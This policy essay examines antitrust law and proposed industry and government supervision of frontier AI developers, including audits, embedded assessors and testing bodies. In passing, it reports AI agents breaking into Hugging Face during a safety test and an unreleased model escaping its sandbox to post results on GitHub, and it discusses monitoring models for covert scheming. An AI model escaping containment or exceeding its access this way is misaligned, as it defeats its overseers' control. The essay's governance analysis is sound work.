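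In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a company alleged that the American Gas Association had refused to approve its gas burner after tests that competitors had influenced. Gas companies then wouldn't supply fuel to anyone who used the burner. The Court let the company sue. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install. The Court refused to protect them from antitrust liability. Both cases involved real safety standards, and the problem in both was that competitors could influence which products passed.

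The notice, hearing and appeal that protect a member from unfair punishment also protect an industry body from a lawsuit. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their telephone lines to a Texas dealer without telling him why or letting him respond. It lost, largely because of that secrecy.

The next table gives a rough guide to the risk for AI developers, although the details of an agreement can change it.

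| What the developers do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Share reports of faults, attacks and dangerous behaviour | Low, if they leave out prices, customers and release plans |
| Develop voluntary tests | Low, if the process is open and no group of rivals controls it |
| Refuse a company membership or a certificate | Higher if customers insist on it, so the body needs published criteria and an appeal |
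| Agree to delay or limit their models | High, because they are agreeing not to compete |

Government guidance and statutes already support the first two activities. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Congress explicitly exempted such sharing in 2015, but only temporarily, and the exemption has already lapsed once. Another law protects standards bodies from triple damages if they notify the government about their work. It doesn't protect the companies that take part, so a developer's lawyers may still worry about liability.

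AI developers' best argument for a new exemption concerns the last row. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that they couldn't defend the agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to hold back a model because racing one another was unsafe would make a similar claim.

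The 2026 dispute over whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption is therefore partly about what they want to do together. Supporters can fairly say that the threat of triple damages might discourage useful cooperation, even where the companies would win in court. Opponents can reply that most safety work is already legal, and that a few dominant companies could use a broad exemption to delay a rival or keep it out. The opponents seem right about testing and incident reports. Agreements to slow down do raise a real legal problem, as supporters say, but an exemption isn't the only way to solve it.

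Government could order the delay itself, so that the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything, or it could closely supervise an agreement between them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court protected brokers' fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC had power over them and had actively used it. A state government can provide similar protection, but if competitors run the arrangement, the state has to supervise it actively. In 2015 the Court denied this protection to North Carolina's dental board, whose practising dentists had tried to drive cheaper teeth-whitening providers out of business without that supervision. If Congress writes an exemption for AI, it could likewise cover only agreements that a federal agency has read and approved, and can cancel.

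## What supervision do AI developers accept from their industry bodies today?

AI developers have agreed to some outside checks on their safety, but industry bodies do very little of this checking. The developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, sets conditions for joining. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a second body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026, and in November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine some of its work from the inside. The table shows how far each arrangement performed the four functions of a supervisor as of early December 2026.

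| Arrangement | Admission | Grades | Monitoring | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Requires proof of ability and of safety processes | None in its published criteria | None in its published criteria | None in its published criteria |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Not among its reported tasks | Would certify auditors, and might test models itself | Undecided |
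| White House accord | Open to companies that choose to sign | None | An outside auditor for each company | None |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI chose the assessors | None | Yes, within limits agreed with OpenAI | None, though assessors can publish findings |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation that its member companies help to fund. As of June 2025, the Forum's *Membership* listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI was not listed, though it later signed the White House accord.

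An applicant to the Forum must prove it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and support safety research, including evaluations by outsiders. It must also take part in the Forum's workshops and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

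The most demanding condition requires a member to show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, and that a review may delay or suspend a model's deployment. Either could cost a company a good deal of money. But a company could meet the condition without ever having delayed a model, and the criteria don't specify how dangerous a model has to be before its developer holds it back.

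These criteria cover only entry. They don't provide for later checks, inspections or grades, and they give no grounds for expulsion. The Forum may handle some of this privately, as INPO does with its grades, but INPO has explained its method in public. An outsider can conclude little more about a Forum member than that it once produced the right evidence. The criteria also don't specify who votes on an application, which matters because the existing members compete with the applicant.

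The three-year funding commitment gives the Forum a little protection from its members. If six members paid equal shares, one resignation would cost it a sixth of its income, but a new member can't leave in its first three years without breaking that commitment. However, the Forum's published criteria don't give it any supervisory work that would provoke a member to threaten to leave.

### The Standards Authority is still a plan

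In July 2026 the AI industry and the Trump administration seemed close to agreeing on a regulator modelled on FINRA, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed something similar. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

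OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

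The plan gives the Standards Authority four main tasks, according to 李:

- supporting tests of models by outsiders before release
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- defining how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors and audit firms

FINRA is a misleading model for the Standards Authority, which would start without compulsory membership or an agency supervising it. It would have FINRA's aims but roughly the legal standing of a trade association. The three companies seem to have understood this, since they first wanted a body with federal oversight.

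Certifying auditors would probably be the Standards Authority's most useful task, because several other arrangements rely on auditors and nobody has settled who is qualified. But certification wouldn't guarantee honest audits, since certified auditors in Gujarat still filed false reports. The reported plans for the Authority don't specify who would assign auditors, pay them or re-check their work. Under those plans, three developers would found the body that approves their own inspectors.

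Much else remains undecided, including how the Standards Authority would enforce its rules and which companies would join. The working group hasn't agreed on whether the Authority should test models itself. A federal centre already does some testing, but some members of the group think the centre has too few resources for the growing workload. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment, and it doesn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. That would give its founders much influence over which of their competitors it covers.

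The reported candidates for its leadership show how hard it may be to find experts without ties to the industry. 李 names Paul Christiano as a possible scientific adviser and describes him as a board member of OpenAI's foundation who also advises the federal testing centre. Another possible adviser is Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has since agreed to assess OpenAI from the inside. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list, and an adviser doesn't have to be as independent as a public governor. But a board that excluded everyone with such ties would lose many of the people who understand the subject best.

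Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the new body, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation. The suspicion is reasonable here, because Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded the Forum with similar goals. The new body would be an improvement if it could inspect a member that didn't want an inspection, but nothing reported so far establishes that it could.

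The Standards Authority does not appear to have launched by early December. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reviews the weeks since September, including the White House accord and the companies' new appeals to Congress, but does not mention a launch. It reports no new laws and "no real enforcement" in that time.

### Four layers of control, and no penalty

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control, which National Law Review sets out:

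1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. The accord mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and detection systems work as intended.
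4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but didn't sign, and at least one company that signed doesn't belong to the Forum.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but it assigns no agency to check compliance, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the other signatories.

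Its third layer has the same weakness as the old audits in Gujarat. Each company finds its own auditor. The accord sets no rules on the auditor's qualifications, independence or methods, and it doesn't require the results to be published. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor and tell the public only that it had passed.

An AI auditor who only confirms that controls exist could have as little effect as the audits of management systems in Responsible Care. The accord's wording also allows an auditor to test a detection system by planting bad behaviour and checking whether the system catches it. How strict the third layer is will depend largely on which kind of audit companies choose.

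There are good arguments for starting this way. National Law Review points out that a duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, because the technology changes fast. The accord states that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. If Congress did so, it could add the missing rules on auditors without designing the rest from scratch.

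Consumer law might also give the accord some force. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. A developer that advertised independent audits but skipped them might face a case like the one against TRUSTe, although the FTC would have trouble detecting this if the audits stayed secret.

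Some developers have since made similar promises to other governments. In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security alongside Canada, France and four other countries. They agreed to allow some independent testing, to give early warnings and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises.

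### OpenAI lets outsiders in

In September 2026, Anthropic promised a stronger kind of monitoring, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with much the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then matched the pledge. The public had recently learned that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test.

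An embedded assessor can find what an ordinary test would miss. Most outside evaluators have examined a model shortly before its release, through the same kind of access a customer has. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that the risks also depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally, which outsiders can't see. The Peach Bottom case supports this, since it took people working inside the nuclear plant to expose the sleeping operators.

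On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four assessors. The table summarises their work. METR will examine reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
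| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Chooses its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Focuses on tests that follow a model's later training |

Depending on the assessment, METR's access at OpenAI can include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with the researchers responsible. METR can also look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. A customer could see far less, and no law required OpenAI to allow this.

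OpenAI's arrangement with its four assessors still falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of them seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. An employee with a serious worry might well keep quiet under those conditions.

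The rules on publishing are more mixed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This right is valuable because readers can at least see where OpenAI has withheld its help.

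Tomek Korbak, a critic of the programme, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees, who later said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise. After the announcement, Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. The published restrictions support his main point that the programme doesn't give employee-level access, though as a dismissed employee he may have a grievance.

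OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. This defence is fair for a first attempt, since a company has legitimate reasons to protect its trade secrets and model security, but it would be more convincing if OpenAI had set dates for widening access. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's commitment.

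GovAI offers a more exact standard, recommending that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear way to escalate serious problems. Apollo's four-month project isn't continuous, and two reports in that time would meet the quarterly pace only until the project ends. OpenAI has a procedure for disputes, but its assessors have no equivalent of the regulator that the engineers at Peach Bottom could turn to.

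The assessors' independence also depends on whether they need OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is reassuring, but a smaller firm might find it hard to criticise a possible buyer. OpenAI's protocols sensibly include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, but these can't stop the company from declining to invite a critical assessor back.

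Anthropic's September pledge was at least as strong as OpenAI's, since it also offered employee-level access and Anthropic had no rival's pledge to match. Its value will depend on the same practical details, especially whether assessors can read internal messages, choose whom to interview and publish unfavourable findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since suggested that Congress require AI developers to have embedded evaluators, which would go further than a voluntary programme.

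These programmes make a developer easier to observe, but they don't amount to supervision by an industry body. Each company negotiates separately with its assessors, outsiders have no common grade for comparing developers, and other developers have no agreed way to act on a bad report. The programmes could still help prepare for such a body, because an association that wanted to inspect its members would need people with experience of doing so.

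### A small federal testing centre

The government agency closest to this work is a small division of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. FINRA collected more than $20 million from a single fine against Robinhood in 2025.

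CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired and fired one within days in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of CAISSI's parent institute has been acting director since then.

Its tests have probably done some good. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* reports that work by the American centre and its British counterpart on model abilities and safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. But OpenAI describes these as partnerships, which give the centres far less power than the NRC has over nuclear plants.

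The centre has stopped publishing its research, so the public can learn little from it. Members of Congress started asking why in August. AI has no equivalent of the NRC's public grades, and it would be hard to produce one quickly. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods might confirm that an agent booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

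The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former government officials. Critics worry that this could lead to findings being softened or suppressed to please the technology industry. Others think a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but an agency whose budget depends on political favour would find it hard to publish a report that the White House dislikes.

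Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. According to Baker Botts, the force's job includes considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. One of its vice chairs, the chairman of the FTC, has enforcement powers, but they come from his agency.

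### The states have gone further

State laws create most of the specific duties that AI developers can't refuse. The lawyer Tam writes in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports or pre-release tests, but none has become law.

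Illinois will require independent audits every year from 2028. This is a stronger commitment than the accord's third layer because a developer can't just opt out. But these are compliance audits, which only check whether a developer follows the existing rules. If the law only requires a developer to follow its own safety plan, even an honest auditor may have to approve a company whose plan is weak.

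California Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two laws on AI auditing. One creates a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November he also released proposals that would go much further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to build its own successors.

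These proposals would supply much of the backstop that the developers' own arrangements lack, but they aren't law yet. For now California can use the courts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can punish a company and force it to disclose documents, but it usually comes after the harm and takes a long time.

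Some developers now say that voluntary supervision isn't enough. On 30 November, Amodei suggested that Congress consider independent audits, a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. He argued that only a law could make every company comply. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", since large developers could afford the fixed costs more easily than small ones.

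Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their own restraint. As Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, the two companies had recently chosen to pause the testing and release of models that didn't meet their safety standards. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These decisions probably cost the companies a good deal and suggest that they take the danger seriously. But each company decided for itself, and its competitors remained free to carry on.

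## How would a delegated supervisor for AI be built?

A supervisor with legal powers could hold every frontier developer to the same rules, which the companies' separate promises can't do. In the summer of 2026, the American government acted without one. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concludes that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this approach was working.

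His design, published on 30 July, was one of three that summer for a body like FINRA. The three differ mostly in the details. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO) in June. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called on 14 July for a standards body to test models. By then, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind roughly agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release and that some body should be able to limit access to the most dangerous ones.

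| | Google's FARO | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Companies that have developed a frontier model | Nobody at first; later, every frontier model must pass before release in the US | All frontier developers, though foreign ones get no vote |
| Who sits on the board | Independent directors and industry representatives, in no set proportion | Members include independent technical experts and open-source representatives | A majority of independent governors, plus elected industry governors |
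| Who pays | The industry | Mostly the industry | Companies that supply computing power, through a levy |
| Who tests | Developers, with outside auditors checking their procedures every year | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body's own staff |
| Who can block a release | Not specified | The body, once its tests are compulsory | The body, if a model fails; the supervising agency can suspend a model already released |
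| Who hears appeals | Not specified | Not specified | The board, then the agency, then a federal court |

Hassabis would have developers volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and would make the tests compulsory once they had proved effective. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs the safety research organisation LawZero, accepted the practical case for this but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to the compulsory stage. Bengio also wanted independent auditors to check that companies met the standards.

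Bengio's worry seems justified. Developers would help write the early tests, and they could delay the compulsory stage by arguing that the tests weren't good enough. ICoCA's certification deadline moved for years under similar conditions. Hassabis can fairly reply that a bad test shouldn't become law just because a date has arrived. A statute could address both concerns by setting the date and letting the supervising agency postpone it only once, and the agency would have to publish its reasons.

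### Choosing the board

Thomas considers the board perhaps the most important design choice. He wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. Members would elect the industry governors, so no developer would have a permanent seat, although each founding company might need a seat at first for political reasons.

Elections won't change the board much while the industry has so few companies. With ten industry seats and six members, every large developer could expect a seat under any voting system.

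Under Thomas's plan, a candidate for independent governor would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents. This should produce governors whom the companies respect, but it also gives the industry a veto. On a board like FINRA's, with 12 public governors and 10 from industry, five industry governors could block every candidate by withholding their votes. If two independent seats were empty, the two groups would be equal in number, and a third vacancy would give the industry a majority. The statute could prevent this by keeping independent governors in office until someone replaces them.

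Thomas also wants board members to serve staggered terms of more than four years and to be removable only by the board itself. He reasons that the president can now dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any supervising agency will follow the politics of the White House. A private board could resist some of that pressure, but it becomes harder to defend in the courts that have struck down private enforcement powers as its freedom from the government grows.

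Hassabis would fill some seats with leading technical experts. Thomas would prefer people with judgement and political skill who are used to challenging management, and he compares them to activist investors. The NASD's history supports Thomas, because its leaders understood the dealers' pricing convention and still didn't investigate it.

Thomas's most original idea is for each developer to name some of its employees as safety officers, who would sit together on a committee that could contact the supervisor's board directly. An officer who signs off a required safety evaluation might need a licence from the supervisor. She would then risk her licence by approving a bad evaluation, and if she refused and lost her job, she would still have a qualification that other employers recognised. Because the company would still choose and pay its officers, the committee could add to outside inspections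 but not replace them.

### Dividing the work among several bodies

Some designs give a single industry body less to do. Three writers for the Council on Foreign Relations, two of them former AI advisers to federal agencies, would separate standards, testing equipment and evaluation from the start. The people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean would take no money from AI companies. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment through an engineering group such as MLCommons, and sharing the equipment would make different evaluators' results easier to compare.

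Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. The suggested pairing is RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, and a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Developers would commit funding and access together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one. The access would include models they use only internally.

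This is a good way to keep a developer from influencing the pass mark, but the developers could still influence the results through the equipment. If the shared tools can't track an AI agent through a week-long task, evaluators may miss failures that happen on day five.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball proposed private certifiers that the government would authorise and oversee. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. This protection could make certification very valuable.

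If certifiers compete, they have a reason to develop faster and cheaper tests. They may also compete by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did when factories could choose among them. The government could respond by withdrawing a lax certifier's authority. If the certifier's clients would then lose their legal protection, they would fear this too, but an official might hesitate to do it for the same reason, especially if the clients included the country's largest AI companies.

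California also relies on private verification in SB 813, one of its two new auditing laws. The other law's independence standards should make it harder for a developer to find a lenient auditor. The number of developers who seek verification will probably depend on how much it helps them in court or with customers.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government more directly involved. On 30 November, he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or third parties they license would carry out compulsory tests. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, lists biology, cybersecurity and loss of control among the dangers these tests would cover.

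| | Council on Foreign Relations writers | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Developers that sign agreements on funding and access | Developers of new frontier models |
| Who governs | Separate organisations, with seats for allied governments and public interest groups | The government |
| Who pays | Outside money for standards, developers for equipment | Not specified |
| Who tests | Public-interest institutions | Agencies, or testers they license |
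| Who can block a release | Not specified | The government |
| Who hears appeals | Not specified | A defined administrative process |

Under Amodei's plan, victims could still sue a company that had met every requirement, so developers would have an incentive to look for dangers that the official tests miss. The legal protection in Ball's plan would weaken that incentive, although it might attract companies that would otherwise refuse outside checks.

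Amodei would also let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Google would have the federal government lead on national security.

Anthropic is helping to found the Standards Authority, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomes voluntary agreements such as the White House accord but thinks they fail if even one company breaks the agreement. On that view, the Standards Authority would be useful until a law is passed.

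### Members paying their examiner

The Council on Foreign Relations writers compare an industry-funded AI evaluator to a credit-rating agency. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, and the arrangement lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's public governors are supposed to prevent a similar problem among brokers, but the writers report concern that such governors can develop conflicts of interest over time.

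FINRA's record gives critics some support. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, who thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to pay for compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG has an interest in finding misconduct because it advises law firms that bring securities cases, but FINRA's decision to label no firms at all is still hard to defend.

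Thomas proposes funding the supervisor through a levy on companies that supply computing power. If the supervisor needed $200 million a year and suppliers sold $100 billion of computing power, a 0.2% levy would raise the money. A developer that bought $10 billion of computing power would pay $20 million of the levy through higher prices, and it couldn't stop paying after a bad inspection unless it gave up the computing power. The law would also set a minimum and a maximum rate, so the industry couldn't use its seats on the board to underfund the supervisor.

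A levy on sales of computing power is better than membership dues. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop AI models as well as selling computing power, so the levy would also have to cover the computers they use themselves. Otherwise they would pay less than rivals that rent.

The Council on Foreign Relations design goes further by banning industry money for standards, so someone else has to pay for them. Congress could, but the standards would then depend on its annual budget. Charities could too, though critics will ask where their money came from. Hot Air already alleges that the organisations likely to evaluate AI models are tied to Anthropic through funding and personal relationships. The accusation is sweeping, but the field is small enough for such ties to be common, and a supervisor should publish them.

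A government regulator funded by taxes mostly avoids this objection. Congress could also create one funded by industry fees, but the objection would apply more strongly to it.

### No settled way to measure danger

A supervisor can enforce a pass mark only if its tests measure something that matters. The Council on Foreign Relations writers don't think the science of AI testing is ready. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it can't be used to distinguish between them. Evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a system after it has passed.

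The uncertainty can be large when failures are rare. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, testers who run it 300 times still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. So 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate close to 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 failures if customers gave the model a million similar tasks.

Hassabis proposes two sensible remedies: the body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and would eventually write secret tests of its own. Secrecy matters because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer. The Council on Foreign Relations writers want the supervisor to admit that its early results are provisional, and to certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single test result.

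Relying on processes is risky, however. Google's FARO would begin with yearly audits of whether each company followed its own safety framework. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, and the company could respond to their findings and submit a plan for fixing problems before the auditors finalised their report. Audits would test substance only later, when better standards existed. If those standards took ten years to develop, FARO's members could spend that time passing the kind of audit that made no measurable difference in Responsible Care.

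Amodei's plan needs even more from the science. It would let the government stop a company from training or using a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Someone would have to measure both and decide whether the safeguards had kept up with the abilities.

Critics who want a ban face the same difficulty. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Officials enforcing it would still have to determine which models are too powerful to control.

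An AI supervisor could use immature tests much as INPO's inspectors use operating data, as evidence to weigh alongside what they see inside the company. Waiting for better science seems unwise, and changing the supervisor wouldn't help, because a government agency would use the same tests.

### What happens when a model fails

Hassabis's tests would happen before a model's public release. But a developer may use a model internally for months before then, which can also be dangerous. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sealed environment meant to keep it off the wider internet, broke out, and posted the results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. A test before public release might have come too late to prevent this.

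Thomas would therefore require models to pass safety evaluations even if only their developer uses them, and would have inspectors also look at training data, training methods and monitoring after release. Amodei would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to improve the next one, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference may reflect how much a developer would lose by waiting longer.

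Compulsory testing can fail if the tester falls behind. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a framework built around compulsory evaluation by the federal testing centre. The centre couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. If the centre could finish 12 evaluations a year and developers submitted 30 models, developers could release the other 18 without a complete evaluation.

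Without a deadline, developers would have to wait. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has called the FINRA idea a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues. In August remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he also called the "self" in self-regulatory a fig leaf for a new government regulator. Kahn reports that a month earlier Sacks thought the idea had merit and was better than direct regulation.

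He is partly right about the name, since a body with compulsory members and a government agency above it doesn't regulate itself in the ordinary sense. His comparison with drugs and aircraft, which he says take years to approve, is less fair because the review would take at most 30 days. The queue is still a risk if the supervisor has too few staff. Government regulators have the same problem, and it gets worse when their budgets depend on politicians who dislike them. As a compromise, a developer whose test is overdue could release its model to a limited group of customers until the supervisor finished.

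A developer that fails a test also needs a way to contest the result. Thomas would start with a settlement process focused on fixing the problem, and keep formal hearings for the few cases the two sides can't settle. The supervisor would impose milder sanctions, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models to the agency.

His three levels of appeal are thorough, but a company under a temporary stop order could lose its lead over rivals before it reached the last level. Urgent appeals would therefore need to finish within days or weeks. Governors from rival companies should also take no part in the case.

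Thomas expects members to support strict enforcement because each rule costs some companies more than others, so some developer will always gain when the supervisor enforces it against a competitor. That may be true, but the same incentive led the NASD to pursue the brokers its market makers disliked, so members' enthusiasm for a case is a poor guide to whether the supervisor should bring it.

Hassabis would even let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the risks became serious enough. Industry influence would be most troubling here, because a company that is ahead can benefit when everyone slows down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this point about Anthropic, which he thought was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leader's interest in slowing down is a good reason to have the government make the decision, even though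 the danger may be real. A government decision would also reduce the antitrust problem.

### A target for spies

An AI supervisor would hold secrets that FINRA does not have to protect. The Council on Foreign Relations writers point out that a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Its findings could also be dangerous, because a report on exactly how a model breaks into a power company's computers would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

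The proposal has three levels of disclosure. The public would see general ratings, each developer would see confidential findings about its own models, and only people with security clearances would see details of the most dangerous abilities. A small group in the intelligence agencies could tell evaluators about current threats but would not write the tests. The proposal calls for these rules to be in place before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits.

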